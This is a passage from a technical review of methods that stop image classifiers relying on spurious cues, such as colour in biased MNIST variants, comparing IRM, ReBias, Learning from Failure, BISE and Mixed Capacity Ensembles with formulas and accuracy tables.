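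Averaging obscures most of the difference because two of the three tests are easy. When the 90% environment is the test set, the colour matches the label in 80% of one training environment and 10% of the other, or 45% overall. Colour is then almost useless in training, so even a model trained the standard way learns to read digits and scores about 72%. Only the test on the reversed environment measures whether a method can avoid relying on colour when it is useful in training.

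On that test, selecting models by training accuracy gave all 14 methods scores between 9.8% and 10.5%. This rule favours models that predict from colour, which reach 85% accuracy on the training environments, compared with 75% for a model that reads the digits perfectly. Some of IRM's 20 models scored much better on the test, as the last row shows, but they could not be identified by training accuracy.

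Leaving one environment out did even worse on the easy tests, where the accuracy of standard training fell from about 72% to 50%. This is probably because a model trained on a single environment learns that environment's colour rule, which is right only 10% or 20% of the time in an environment where the colours are reversed. Settings that train the model so badly that it merely guesses score 50%, so they are chosen instead.

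When settings were chosen using the test environment, IRM beat standard training by 30 points. Both methods had 20 attempts, so this is evidence that IRM can produce better models, but not that someone without reversed images could obtain one. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz say that selection on the test environment is not a valid way to benchmark methods. They evaluated each combination of settings on it only once, at the end of training, and argued that a method without a rule for choosing its settings is incomplete.

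### How training begins

The network's starting point can also decide the result. Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou (2022), in *Rich Feature Construction for the Optimization-Generalization Dilemma*, tested IRMv1 and five other multi-environment training methods on Arjovsky's digits. When they applied the methods' penalties from the first step, to a network with random weights, IRMv1 scored 54.0% on the reversed test and the others between 44% and 54%. When they started with standard training and added the penalty later, IRMv1 scored 68.9%. Standard training alone scored 27.3%, and a network trained without colour scored 72.1%.

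Zhang and colleagues chose the strength of the penalty and the length of the initial training using test accuracy, which inflates these figures. They say this is hard to avoid on such a small dataset. Even with that advantage, no method worked when training started from random weights. The best length of initial training differed between methods, and too much initial training could lower accuracy by more than 20%.

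Another experiment started with a network that already recognised the digits and ignored colour, then trained it with the strongest IRMv1 penalty considered. Accuracy still fell as training continued, because the network gradually went back to using colour. A poor score for IRMv1 can therefore mean that training never reached a good solution, or that it reached one and the penalty failed to keep the network there.

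Zhang and colleagues then gave every method the same, better starting point. They trained a network, divided the training images into those it got right and those it got wrong, and trained a second network to do well on both groups. They then trained a third network to reproduce the outputs of the first two, so its features covered both colour and shape. With these features fixed, the six methods scored between 68.4% and 70.4%, compared with 50.7% to 69.3% after ordinary initial training. Most of the apparent difference between the methods had therefore come from how training began.

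### Tuning without bias labels

Many recent methods train without bias labels but still depend on them to select the final model. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) compares many methods and selects the final version of each by worst-group accuracy, which requires group labels. This treats the methods equally, but a user without labels would not get the scores reported for the methods that train without them.

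Having the labels may not be enough if the tuning set is small. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) compared five debiasing methods with little data and a strong bias in both the training and tuning sets, and found that having too few conflicting images made the choice of settings unreliable. In MNIST, for example, a tuning set of 6,000 images at a bias rate of 0.995 contains about 30 conflicting ones. If a model's true accuracy on such images is 70%, its measured accuracy has a standard error of about 8 points, so which of two similar models scores higher is largely luck. At a rate of 0.999, there are about six conflicting images, and each one changes the measured accuracy by about 17 points.

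One way around the problem is to use a method that needs less tuning. Several methods look for conflicting images early in training, when a network has learned the cue but not yet memorised the exceptions, and experimenters usually need bias labels to find the right moment. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026) looks for them after training has finished. By then the network classifies both conflicting and non-conflicting images correctly, but it has fitted the conflicting ones individually, so its predictions on them change more easily. Kumar applies a fixed disturbance to every training image, treats those whose predicted label changes as likely conflicts, and uses them to rebalance the training data.

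The procedure uses no bias labels at any stage. On Waterbirds it raised worst-group accuracy from 57.3% to 80.8%, closing about 82% of the gap to the 85.8% that Kumar reached using the true groups. Someone still has to choose the kind and size of the disturbance, but the method no longer depends on stopping at the right moment.

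## Methods that are told about the cue

Kumar's procedure needs no annotations, but many debiasing methods need some information about the cue. An experimenter who planted the cue can easily supply this information. Some methods use the colour of every training image, some use a mask over the pixels to ignore, and others need only the fact that the cue is a colour. Extra information usually makes the task easier, so a score is hard to interpret unless the reader knows what information the method used.

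### Bias labels

The simplest way to use bias labels is to give rare combinations of digit and colour more weight in the training loss. For ten digits and ten colours, De Moura Matos and colleagues weight each image by

$$r = \begin{cases} \dfrac{1}{10\rho} & \text{if its colour matches its label} \\[2ex] \dfrac{9}{10(1-\rho)} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

At a bias rate of 0.99, a matching image has a weight of about 0.1 and a conflicting image has a weight of 90. Conflicting images make up 90% of the total weight, which matches their share of an unbiased test set. A rule that uses only colour has a weighted error of 90%, so it is no better than guessing.

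Reweighting doesn't add new images, however. At a rate of 0.999, about 60 of the 60,000 images carry 90% of the weight. A network could reach zero weighted error by memorising those 60 and using colour for the rest, without learning to recognise digits.

Kim and colleagues used colour labels to remove colour from the network's features. Their adversarial method has three parts: an extractor *f* that turns an image into features, a head *g* that predicts the digit from those features, and a second head *h* that predicts the colour from them. The objective is

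$$\min_{f,g}\,\max_{h}\;\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{digit}}(f,g) \;-\; \lambda\,H\big(h(f(x))\big) \;-\; \mu\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{colour}}(f,h)$$

The two losses are the errors in predicting digit and colour, and *H* is the entropy of the colour prediction, which is highest when *h* gives every colour the same probability. The constants λ and μ set the strength of the last two terms. *h* learns to predict the colour, while *f* learns features that make *h* wrong or uncertain. Gradient reversal trains both in one pass by flipping the sign of the gradient from *h* before it reaches *f*.

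Kim and colleagues computed each image's colours by shrinking it by a factor of four and rounding its colour values to eight levels, so nobody had to annotate the colours.

On the paper's own coloured digits, the method beat standard training at every colour variance. It did about as well as a network trained and tested on grey images, and usually slightly better. This slight advantage is plausible because converting the images to grey leaves some of the colour cue as brightness.

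The method did worse on Biased MNIST (Bahng). In *Unbiased Classification through Bias-Contrastive and Bias-Balanced Learning*, Hong and Yang (2021) introduced BiasBal, which trains the classifier towards a distribution where cue and label are balanced. *Unbiased Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2022) compares their results with those of other methods that use bias labels. The table gives unbiased accuracy in per cent.

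| Method | 0.99 | 0.995 | 0.997 | 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 90.8 | 79.5 | 62.5 | 11.8 |
| Adversarial (Kim and colleagues) | 86.0 | 72.5 | 57.2 | 18.2 |
| EnD | 94.8 | 94.0 | 82.7 | 59.5 |
| BiasBal | 96.3 | 93.9 | 91.2 | 76.8 |
| FairKL with a contrastive loss | 97.9 | 97.0 | 96.2 | 90.5 |

The adversarial method scored below standard training at every rate except 0.999. One possible reason is that penalising all information about colour also discourages the network from recognising digits. Digit and colour nearly always go together in training, so features that identify the digit also reveal the likely colour.

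Among conflicting images, the digit rules out only one of the ten colours, so it gives log₂(10/9), or about 0.15 bits, of information about the colour. In the whole training set, at a rate of 0.99, it gives 3.21 bits. De Moura Matos and colleagues propose measuring their colour penalty only on conflicting images, which would avoid most of the conflict. But the conflict can't be the whole explanation, because the adversarial method worked on Kim and colleagues' coloured digits, which also had a strong link between colour and label. Differences in tuning may also have contributed.

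EnD and FairKL compare the features of different images instead. *EnD* (Tartaglione, Barbano and Grangetto, 2021) adds two terms to the loss. One makes the features of images with the same colour less alike, and the other makes the features of the same digit on different colours more alike. At a rate of 0.997, the first term alone raised accuracy from 33.4% to 45.7%, the second alone raised it to 75.4%, and both together raised it to 83.7%. The second term needs pairs of images showing the same digit on different colours, so it applies to few pairs when conflicting images are scarce.

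FairKL works on a similar principle, but it matches the spread of the distances between features as well as their average. For images of the same digit, for example, it pushes the distances between differently coloured images towards the same distribution as the distances between same-coloured images.

Some published scores in this group also depend on how the experimenter altered the training images. Hong and Yang combined BiasBal with a second loss, BiasCon, and reported 97.3% at a rate of 0.997. *Unbiased Supervised Contrastive Learning* re-ran the combination without random colour changes or repeated conflicting images and got 82.8%. Random colour changes weaken a colour cue whichever loss is used.

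The same problem affects a more recent result. *Context-Enriched Contrastive Loss* (2025) reports 90.4% at a rate of 0.9997, where a full training set would have only about 18 conflicting images. Its training randomly changes the colours of 80% of images and turns 20% grey, so the new loss may not account for the whole result.

### Marked regions

A person who can't name the cue's value in each image may still be able to mark where it is. Ross and colleagues used such marks to penalise the input gradients of pixels that should not matter. Their loss can be written as

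$$L = \mathcal{L}_{\text{digit}} + \lambda_1 \sum_{n,d} A_{nd}\,G_{nd}^{2} + \lambda_2 \lVert\theta\rVert^2, \qquad G_{nd} = \sum_{k} \frac{\partial \log p_k(x_n)}{\partial x_{nd}}$$

The first term is the usual error in predicting the digit. *G* is the input gradient at pixel *d* of image *n*, summed over the ten digits, and *p*ₖ is the predicted probability of digit *k*. The mask value *A* is 1 if the pixel should not matter and 0 otherwise, so the penalty applies only to marked pixels. The last term is an ordinary penalty on large weights θ. Ross and colleagues chose to shrink gradients in irrelevant areas rather than enlarge them in relevant ones because nobody knows in advance how large the gradients should be. A good model can have small gradients everywhere when it is confident.

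With the grey corner squares marked in the Decoy MNIST training images, the penalty raised test accuracy from 55% to about 96%, the same as the network scored on plain MNIST. Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022), in *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*, repeated the test with a network that started at 78.9%. The penalty raised its accuracy to 98.8%, again the same as without the squares. On a version with pictures of clothing instead of digits, accuracy rose from 58.3% to 89.4%, compared with 89.1% without the decoy.

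Friedrich and colleagues also tried HINT, which rewards attention to the right region but doesn't prevent a network from using the wrong one as well. HINT scored 96.6% on the digits but only 58.2% on the clothing, no better than standard training.

They then measured how strongly explanations of the network's predictions focused on the square. The score fell from 23.1% to 0.0% with input gradients, but only from 59.8% to 32.1% with LIME. Ross's penalty directly minimises input gradients, so the zero shows that the optimisation worked but is weak evidence that the network ignores the square. Test accuracy with random squares had fully recovered, which is better evidence.

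Ross and colleagues set the penalty's strength, λ₁, without using the tuning accuracy, which the squares would have inflated. They recommend increasing λ₁ until the first two terms of the loss are about equal, and found that an error of a factor of ten in λ₁ made little difference. A user can apply this rule without any unbiased images.

The penalty also doesn't need a mask for every image. On the toy dataset where a network preferred the corner pixels, providing masks for about 1,000 images, or 5% of the data, made the network switch to the other rule. Fifty masks were enough if every training batch included some of them.

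Ross and colleagues also tried the method without masks. They trained a network, marked the pixels where its gradients were largest, and trained a second network with a penalty on those pixels. On Decoy MNIST, the second network recovered the baseline accuracy. A person still has to choose between the networks, and after further repetitions some networks relied on the squares again.

Like ISNets, the penalty can't help against coloured strokes, where the cue and the digit share the same pixels.

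### ReBias and the kind of cue

Bahng and colleagues designed ReBias for cues that are hard to label or mark. Their main example is texture in photographs. There are too many textures to list, and texture covers the same pixels as the object. But it is easy to build a network that processes only small patches of an image and therefore has to rely on texture. ReBias trains the main network to differ from this limited one.

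For coloured digits, the main network *f* has four convolutional layers with 7 × 7 filters. The partner *g* is Bahng and colleagues' colour-only network, which has the same layers but with 1 × 1 filters. Both networks average their results over the whole image before classifying it, so the partner can measure how much of each colour an image contains but not how the pixels are arranged.

To measure whether the two networks rely on the same information, Bahng and colleagues use the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). For a batch of *m* images, a simple version is

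$$\text{HSIC}(f,g) = \frac{1}{(m-1)^2}\sum_{i,j}\tilde{K}^{f}_{ij}\,\tilde{K}^{g}_{ij}$$

*K*ᶠ is a table of how similar the main network's features are for each pair of images, and *K*ᵍ is the same table for the partner network. The tilde means the averages have been subtracted, so a positive entry marks a pair that is more similar than usual. HSIC is large when the same pairs are similar in both networks. With the type of similarity measure Bahng and colleagues use, the exact value of HSIC is zero only if the two sets of features are statistically independent.

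When a 3 and a 7 are both on blue, the partner's features for them are nearly the same, so the penalty pushes the main network's features apart. When one 3 is on blue and another is on yellow, the partner's features are very different, so the penalty pulls the main network's features together. Both changes help the main network recognise digits.

The penalty pushes apart the features of two 3s on blue, even though they show the same digit. In most pairs of 3s in the training set, both are on blue. As with the adversarial method, full independence from colour would conflict with learning the digits, so ReBias adds HSIC as a penalty instead of requiring it to be zero.

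The full objective is

$$\min_{f}\left\{\mathcal{L}(f) + \lambda \max_{g}\Big(\text{HSIC}(f,g) - \lambda_g\,\mathcal{L}(g)\Big)\right\}$$

where 𝓛 is the classification error and both constants are 1. Training alternates between two updates on each batch:

1. Change *f* to reduce its classification error and its HSIC with *g*.
2. Change *g* to reduce its own classification error and increase its HSIC with *f*.

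The second update stops *f* from lowering the penalty just by changing how it represents colour. If *f* still uses colour in another form, *g* can adapt, and the penalty rises again.

### Bahng and colleagues' comparison

Bahng and colleagues compared ReBias with standard training and three other methods at four bias rates, running each combination three times. RUBi and LearnedMixin used the same 1 × 1 partner network as ReBias. RUBi rescales the main network's outputs using the partner's, so that images whose labels can be predicted from colour count for less in training. LearnedMixin adds the two networks' outputs together during training and uses only the main network at test time. HEX is instead designed to remove a measure of texture based on patterns of grey levels.

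The table gives average accuracy in per cent. Bahng and colleagues call the second test in-distribution, but all of its images must have had matching colours, because the colour-only partner scored 100% on it even at a bias rate of 0.99. *EnD* also describes the test this way.

| Method | Unbiased, 0.99 | 0.995 | 0.997 | 0.999 | Matching colours, 0.99 | 0.995 | 0.997 | 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
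| Standard training | 89.1 | 72.1 | 33.4 | 10.4 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| HEX | 24.7 | 19.7 | 16.6 | 10.8 | 66.6 | 80.8 | 77.7 | 71.3 |
| LearnedMixin | 88.3 | 78.2 | 50.2 | 12.1 | 33.6 | 17.5 | 6.7 | 2.9 |
| RUBi | 93.6 | 90.4 | 43.0 | 13.7 | 100 | 99.5 | 99.4 | 99.9 |
| ReBias | 88.1 | 76.0 | 64.2 | 22.7 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The best method depends on the bias rate. ReBias beat RUBi by 21 points at 0.997 but lost to it by 14 at 0.995. At 0.99, ReBias was slightly worse than standard training. ReBias has the highest average over the four rates, 62.7% against RUBi's 60.2%, but RUBi leads by 10 points when only the two lower rates are averaged.

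LearnedMixin nearly always failed when the colour matched the digit. At 0.997 it scored 6.7% on these images, worse than random guessing. A network that ignored colour would not score below chance, so LearnedMixin must have learned to avoid the digit that the colour indicates. This probably happens because the method adds the outputs of the main network and its partner. The partner already gives the right answer on matching images, so the main network mostly has to correct it on the others, where the colour is always wrong.

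Unbiased accuracy understates how well LearnedMixin did on conflicting images. Without the matching tenth of the test set, its accuracy at a rate of 0.99 is 94.4%, ahead of RUBi (92.9%), standard training (87.9%) and ReBias (86.8%).

Hong and Yang also ran these methods, and *Context-Enriched Contrastive Loss* reprints their unbiased accuracies:

| Bias rate | Standard training | LearnedMixin | RUBi | ReBias |
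|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 88.9 | 91.5 | 85.9 | 88.4 |
| 0.995 | 74.5 | 80.9 | 71.8 | 75.4 |
| 0.997 | 57.2 | 56.0 | 49.6 | 65.8 |
| 0.999 | 11.8 | 10.5 | 10.6 | 26.5 |

RUBi lost its earlier wins and scored below standard training at every rate. ReBias's scores hardly changed, but its lead over standard training at a rate of 0.997 shrank from 31 points to 9. Most of the original lead came from standard training's low and highly variable score. De Moura Matos and colleagues later got 66.1% at this rate from standard training with the same architecture, about the same as ReBias's score.

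Their paper swaps RUBi's original scores for 0.995 and 0.997, so RUBi appears to improve as the bias gets stronger. The table in *EnD* has them in the right order.

### Does a coloured background suit ReBias?

Bahng and colleagues say that a good partner should be able to capture the cue but should not capture the signal. On their dataset, the 1 × 1 partner meets both conditions almost perfectly, with 100% accuracy on matching colours and 10.0% on random ones, so the cue is very easy for ReBias to isolate.

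The dataset also suited RUBi and LearnedMixin, which had the same partner as ReBias. HEX was at a disadvantage because its grey-level measure was not designed to detect colour. The comparison with RUBi and LearnedMixin is therefore more informative than the one with HEX, but it only shows how the methods perform with an almost ideal partner.

Coloured strokes would probably work as well, since a single bright pixel still shows the colour. The method would fail on a cue that depends on position. In Bassi and colleagues' images, the position of added white pixels indicates the digit. If every digit has the same number of them, a partner that averages over single pixels can't distinguish the positions, so the penalty doesn't discourage the main network from using them. Clark and colleagues' Patch, with its random distracting colours, would cause a similar problem.

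A partner with larger filters might detect such cues, but it could also learn parts of the digits. ReBias would then push the main network away from the handwriting.

ReBias has also done less well on a cue more complex than a flat colour. In Corrupted CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, each class usually has its own type of image damage, such as frost or altered brightness. *Unbiased Supervised Contrastive Learning* reports 22.3% accuracy for ReBias and 23.1% for standard training when 0.5% of the training images conflict with the cue. With 5% conflicting images, ReBias was ahead by 4 points. Classifying these photographs is also much harder than reading digits, so the cue may not be the only reason for the weaker results.

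### Searching for an unbiased subnetwork

De Moura Matos and colleagues (2026) asked whether a biased network already contains a less biased one. Their method, BISE, uses bias labels but leaves the network's weights unchanged:

1. Train a network in the standard way and freeze its weights.
2. Give each filter a switch that can turn its output off.
3. Train an extra classifier to predict the colour from the network's features.
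4. Adjust the switches to reduce the reweighted digit error and the information about colour that the extra classifier can extract, while continuing to train that classifier.
5. Remove the filters whose switches are off.

For Biased MNIST (Bahng), the network has 531,210 weights but only 240 switches. The table gives unbiased accuracy in per cent, averaged over three runs. De Moura Matos and colleagues normally used an unbiased tuning set to pick the best set of switches; the fourth column shows the result without it. The last column shows accuracy for subnetworks that they selected with the tuning set and then trained further on the biased images with the reweighted loss.

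| Bias rate | Standard training | Subnetwork | Subnetwork, no tuning set | Subnetwork after more training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 88.9 | 96.1 | 95.7 | 98.1 |
| 0.995 | 75.1 | 92.2 | 91.2 | 96.3 |
| 0.997 | 66.1 | 90.8 | 88.3 | 95.9 |
| 0.999 | 10.0 | 15.7 | 14.7 | 60.5 |

At 0.997, removing about a third of the network's parameters raised accuracy by 25 points. The network had therefore learned much more about shape from standard training than its accuracy reflected, but the colour filters had a stronger influence on its predictions.

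At 0.999, even an earlier method that searches for subnetworks using unbiased training images reached only 19.9%. The network had probably learned almost nothing about shape that a subnetwork could recover, so its weights had to change. Further training raised accuracy to 60.5%, which is below the 76.8% reported for BiasBal and the 90.5% for FairKL.

At a rate of 0.99, a little over half of BISE's 7-point gain comes from reweighting. Choosing the switches with neither reweighting nor the colour penalty raised accuracy from 88.9% to 91.9%. Adding only reweighting gave 96.0%, adding only the colour penalty gave 91.1%, and adding both gave 96.1%. The colour penalty mainly made the subnetworks smaller. Reweighting may work well partly because 240 on-off switches leave little room to memorise the conflicting images.

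BISE did not need the true bias labels either. De Moura Matos and colleagues trained another network for one pass through the data and used its digit predictions as substitute colour labels. With these, BISE scored 95.8%, 92.0% and 90.4% at the three lower rates, within half a point of its scores with the true colours.

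## Methods that must find the cue themselves

BISE could work without colour labels because, as De Moura Matos and colleagues note, a network's predictions after one pass through the data closely reflect the colour. Many debiasing methods get no bias labels, masks or description of the cue, and instead assume that the cue is easier to learn than the signal. Vandenhirtz, Manduchi and colleagues (2023) call this the easy-to-learn assumption in *Signal Is Harder to Learn than Bias*. *Towards Real-world Debiasing* (2024) describes the usual pattern, in which one network captures the cue and its behaviour then guides the training of another network that should ignore the cue.

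### What a network learns first

Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Failure*, tested the assumption by training networks on coloured digits at a bias rate of 0.99, once to classify the digit and once to classify the colour. The table gives unbiased accuracy in per cent.

| Task | Misleading feature | Trained on biased images | Trained on unbiased images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the digit | Colour | 50.3 | 96.4 |
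| Name the colour | Digit | 99.97 | 100 |

The correlation was harmful in only one direction. Nam and colleagues call a bias malignant if it lowers unbiased accuracy and benign if it doesn't.

The two cases also differed during training. When the network was trained to classify the digit, its loss on aligned images quickly fell towards zero. Its loss on conflicting images rose at first and started to fall only once the loss on aligned images was near zero. When the network was trained to classify the colour, the two losses were almost the same. A method can therefore look for conflicting images by their high loss early in training, without knowing what the cue is.

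How quickly a network learns a cue also depends on the bias rate. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* analyses an idealised, very wide network with two classes and finds that the cue dominates early training if

$$\beta_s(2\alpha - 1) > \beta_c$$

α is the bias rate, and β_s and β_c are the strengths of the cue and the signal. At a bias rate of 0.995, the cue only has to be 1% stronger than the signal. At 0.8 it has to be 67% stronger, so the same colour could satisfy the assumption at 0.995 but not at 0.8.

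The paper leaves the two strengths unknown, so nobody can use the condition to check a new dataset in advance. Vandenhirtz and colleagues complain that the field has no theoretical definition of "ease of learning". *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) approaches the problem through the neural tangent kernel, a description of how very wide networks learn. The kernel's top eigenfunctions are the patterns such a network fits fastest. One of the paper's test datasets has a 3 × 3 patch in the corner of 95% of the digits 0 to 4 and 5% of the digits 5 to 9.

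### Learning from Failure

Nam and colleagues train a biased network and a debiased network side by side on the same batches. The biased network minimises the generalised cross-entropy loss

$$\text{GCE}(p) = \frac{1-p^q}{q}$$

where *p* is the probability it gives to the correct label. They set *q* to 0.7. The gradient of this loss is the ordinary cross-entropy gradient multiplied by *p*^*q*. An image with *p* = 0.9 keeps 93% of its usual influence on training, but one with *p* = 0.1 keeps only 20%. Colour produces most of the network's early successes, so the aligned images keep their influence and the reliance on colour reinforces itself.

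The debiased network uses ordinary cross-entropy, with each image weighted by

$$W = \frac{\text{CE}_B}{\text{CE}_B + \text{CE}_D}$$

where CE_B and CE_D are the two networks' losses on that image. Suppose the debiased network gives a probability of 0.5 to the correct label for two different 3s. If one is in the usual colour and the biased network gives it 0.99, its weight is about 0.01. If the other is in the colour for 7 and the biased network gives it 0.01, its weight is about 0.87, or 60 times as much. To keep training stable, Nam and colleagues compute the weights from running averages of the losses.

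The table gives unbiased accuracy in per cent, averaged over three runs, for a fully connected network with three hidden layers. Group DRO, unlike Learning from Failure, was given the colour of every training image.

| Bias rate | Standard training | Learning from Failure | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 77.6 | 85.4 | 84.5 |
| 0.98 | 62.3 | 80.5 | 76.3 |
| 0.99 | 50.3 | 74.0 | 71.3 |
| 0.995 | 35.3 | 63.4 | 59.7 |

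Learning from Failure won at every rate, though Group DRO optimises the worst group and not the average.

The method depends on exaggerating the bias. When Nam and colleagues trained the biased network with ordinary cross-entropy, with the cue matching the label in 99% of training images, the debiased network's accuracy fell from 74.0% to 49.9%, no better than standard training. An ordinary network classifies nearly half of the conflicting images correctly, so its losses don't reliably identify them. The deliberately biased network performed close to random guessing on those images.

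Nam and colleagues also tried to make the colour harder to learn by adding random noise to it. Results changed little across the four noise levels, with standard training scoring between 49.7% and 51.0% and Learning from Failure between 72.5% and 75.9%. But the largest standard deviation they used was 0.05, about a third of the smallest that Kim and colleagues used, if both measured colour from 0 to 1. Colour probably remained very easy to learn at all four levels, so this is a weak test of the assumption.

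### Swapping features

Giving a conflicting image more weight doesn't add new handwriting. In their 2021 paper, Lee and colleagues found that training on more varied conflicting images helped more than showing the same few more often. When half of every training batch was conflicting images, drawn from a dataset where only 1% of images conflicted, unbiased accuracy was 67.2%. When only 1% of each batch was conflicting, but those images came from a dataset where 5% conflicted, accuracy was 78.0%.

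"Learning Debiased Representation via Disentangled Feature Augmentation" combines features from different aligned images. It trains two encoders, one for shape and one for colour, with the same two kinds of loss as Learning from Failure. After 10,000 training steps, it starts shuffling the colour features within each batch. The shape features of an aligned 3 might then be joined to the colour features of an aligned 7, and the classifier must still predict 3. The combination works like a new conflicting image, without the method having to generate one.

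At a bias rate of 0.99, standard training scored 52.1% and the two encoders without swapping scored 74.0%. Swapping features from the start gave 72.3%, and delaying the swapping gave 81.7%. Lee and colleagues explain that early swapping does worse because the encoders have not yet separated shape from colour, so the swapped features are mostly noise.

At 0.995, feature swapping scored 65.2%, compared with 52.5% for Learning from Failure and 35.2% for standard training. ReBias, which uses prior knowledge that the cue is a colour, scored 70.5% in the same comparison.

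Vandenhirtz and colleagues tested both methods over a wider range of bias rates, generating a new dataset for each run. They also tested their own method, which weights each image by (1 − *p*)^*q*, where *p* is the probability the biased network assigns to the correct label. The table gives unbiased accuracy in per cent.

| Bias rate | Standard training | Learning from Failure | Feature swapping | Vandenhirtz's method |
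|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 94.9 | 70.2 | 90.9 | 85.2 |
| 0.9 | 91.2 | 82.0 | 89.1 | 85.4 |
| 0.95 | 85.5 | 81.2 | 85.5 | 86.1 |
| 0.98 | 73.3 | 77.0 | 82.4 | 83.8 |
| 0.99 | 59.4 | 68.9 | 76.3 | 80.0 |
| 0.995 | 43.7 | 60.4 | 64.0 | 71.6 |

Standard training beat all three debiasing methods at rates of 0.8 and 0.9. Vandenhirtz and colleagues conclude that the easy-to-learn assumption probably fails at these rates. Learning from Failure lost 12 points when the share of conflicting images rose from 10% to 20%, although these are the images it is meant to learn from. With that many conflicting images, the biased network probably learns some shape as well as colour, which would make its loss high on badly written digits as well as oddly coloured ones.

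### Mixed Capacity Ensembles

Clark and colleagues use network size, rather than the order of learning, to separate the cue from the signal. Their method, Mixed Capacity Ensembling (MCE), trains a small network and a large one together. They argue that a good model of a task needs some minimum complexity, so patterns that a much simpler model can capture are likely to be biases.

For an image *x*, the small network outputs *f*_l(*x*) and the large one *f*_h(*x*), each with one number per class. Let *p*_y be the share of each class in the training data. The method forms three predictions, each rescaled so that its probabilities add up to 1:

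$$\hat{y}^{e} \propto f_h(x)\,f_l(x)\,p_y \qquad \hat{y}^{l} \propto f_l(x)\,p_y \qquad \hat{y}^{h} \propto f_h(x)\,p_y$$

They belong to the ensemble, the small network and the large network. The training loss is

$$\sum_i \left[ L(\hat{y}^{e}_i, y_i) + w\,L(\hat{y}^{l}_i, y_i) \right]$$

where *L* is the cross-entropy and *w* is 0.2 in the main experiments. Either network could supply the colour to the ensemble. If the small one does so, its own loss falls too, so training favours that arrangement. The large network gets no credit for its own accuracy, and contributes most by learning what the small one can't. At test time, Clark and colleagues use only the large network.

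The extra term is only a mild incentive, so the large network might still learn some of the colour. To prevent this, Clark and colleagues want the two networks' features to be conditionally independent given the label. For coloured digits, this means that once the digit is known, the small network's features give no further information about the large network's.

#### Why the predictions can be multiplied

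Call the two sets of features *x*_l and *x*_h. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(y \mid x_h, x_l) \propto P(x_h, x_l \mid y)\,P(y)$$

Under conditional independence, the joint probability splits into two factors:

$$P(x_h, x_l \mid y)\,P(y) = P(x_h \mid y)\,P(x_l \mid y)\,P(y)$$

Applying Bayes' rule to each factor, and dropping terms that don't depend on *y*, gives

$$P(y \mid x_h, x_l) \propto \frac{P(y \mid x_h)}{P(y)} \cdot \frac{P(y \mid x_l)}{P(y)} \cdot P(y)$$

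This is the ensemble's formula, provided that each network outputs its own correct probabilities divided by the class shares.

Suppose two classes are equally common, and the colour favours class A by 9 to 1 while the shape favours it by 4 to 1. If the two cues are conditionally independent, multiplying their odds gives the correct 36 to 1, or about 97%. But if both networks have learned only the colour, multiplying gives 81 to 1 when the true odds are still 9 to 1. Counting the same evidence twice raises the ensemble's average cross-entropy from about 0.33 to 0.45. Removing the colour from one network would bring the loss back down.

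#### The inner optimisation

The networks could avoid this penalty without separating their features. If each reported odds of 3 to 1 for the colour, the product would be the correct 9 to 1. Clark and colleagues close this loophole by not letting the networks choose their own confidence. Each training step works as follows:

1. Pass a batch of images through both networks to get their features.
2. For each network, fit a small linear classifier that predicts the labels as well as possible from that network's features alone.
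3. Multiply the two classifiers' predictions as above and compute the loss.
4. Update both networks, taking into account how a change in the features would change the best classifiers.

If the large network's features contain the colour, the classifier in step 2 will extract the full 9 to 1 ratio. The network can prevent this only by removing the colour from its features. Training in which computing the loss requires solving another optimisation problem is called bi-level optimisation.

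A small change in the features could cause a large change in the best classifier, so Clark and colleagues penalize large classifier weights. They also use large batches, of 1,000 images for the digits, so that a classifier fitted to one batch is a fair estimate of the best one. Test images have no labels, so at test time they use a classifier fitted to a large sample of the training data. The procedure roughly doubled training time for a ResNet-18 on photographs.

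### The comparison on three cues

Clark and colleagues tested MCE on their Background, Patch and Split digits, with 200 training images per digit, a bias rate of 0.9 and 100 trials. The large network had a convolutional layer with eight 7 × 7 filters, followed by a 128-unit layer. The small network had only a 128-unit layer.

The table gives unbiased accuracy, then in-distribution accuracy, both in per cent. "No independence" leaves out the inner optimisation. "Simplified updates" fits the classifiers but ignores how they depend on the features. The adversarial version uses extra classifiers to discourage each network from carrying information about the other's output. In the last row, a model that reads the cue directly replaces the small network.

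| Method | Background | Patch | Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 67.8 / 95.5 | 58.5 / 90.3 | 88.8 / 94.7 |
| MCE | 81.2 / 93.9 | 74.3 / 86.7 | 92.4 / 93.7 |
| MCE, no independence | 78.8 / 95.0 | 69.4 / 85.5 | 91.3 / 93.9 |
| MCE, simplified updates | 78.4 / 94.3 | 71.9 / 86.7 | 92.4 / 93.8 |
| MCE, adversarial version | 80.6 / 93.4 | 70.3 / 82.8 | 91.2 / 93.4 |
| Cue given | 84.6 / 91.2 | 73.0 / 79.7 | 91.3 / 91.6 |

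MCE raised unbiased accuracy by 13, 16 and 4 points and lowered in-distribution accuracy by 1 to 4 points. Most of the gain came from training the large network alongside a small one, since the gains were still 11, 11 and 3 points without the independence constraint. The constraint helped most on Patch, where it added 5 points. Simplified updates did as well as the full method on Split, but on Background they did slightly worse than training without the constraint.

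Testing only one cue would have been misleading. On Background, the adversarial version looks almost as good as MCE, and knowing the cue looks like a clear advantage. On Patch, the adversarial version is 4 points behind MCE, and knowing the cue no longer helps. Clark and colleagues' small network also learned enough of all three cues to help, with the same design and the same *w*, so the method isn't specialised for one kind of pattern.

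#### Why knowing the cue didn't always win

On Patch and Split, MCE beat the model that was given the cue. The table separates aligned from conflicting images, which helps to explain why. It shows the accuracies, in per cent, implied by the reported results, assuming that a random cue matches the label a tenth of the time on Background and Patch and a quarter of the time on Split.

| Cue | Images | Standard training | MCE | Cue given |
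|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | Aligned | 99 | 96 | 92 |
| | Conflicting | 64 | 80 | 84 |
| Patch | Aligned | 94 | 88 | 81 |
| | Conflicting | 55 | 73 | 72 |
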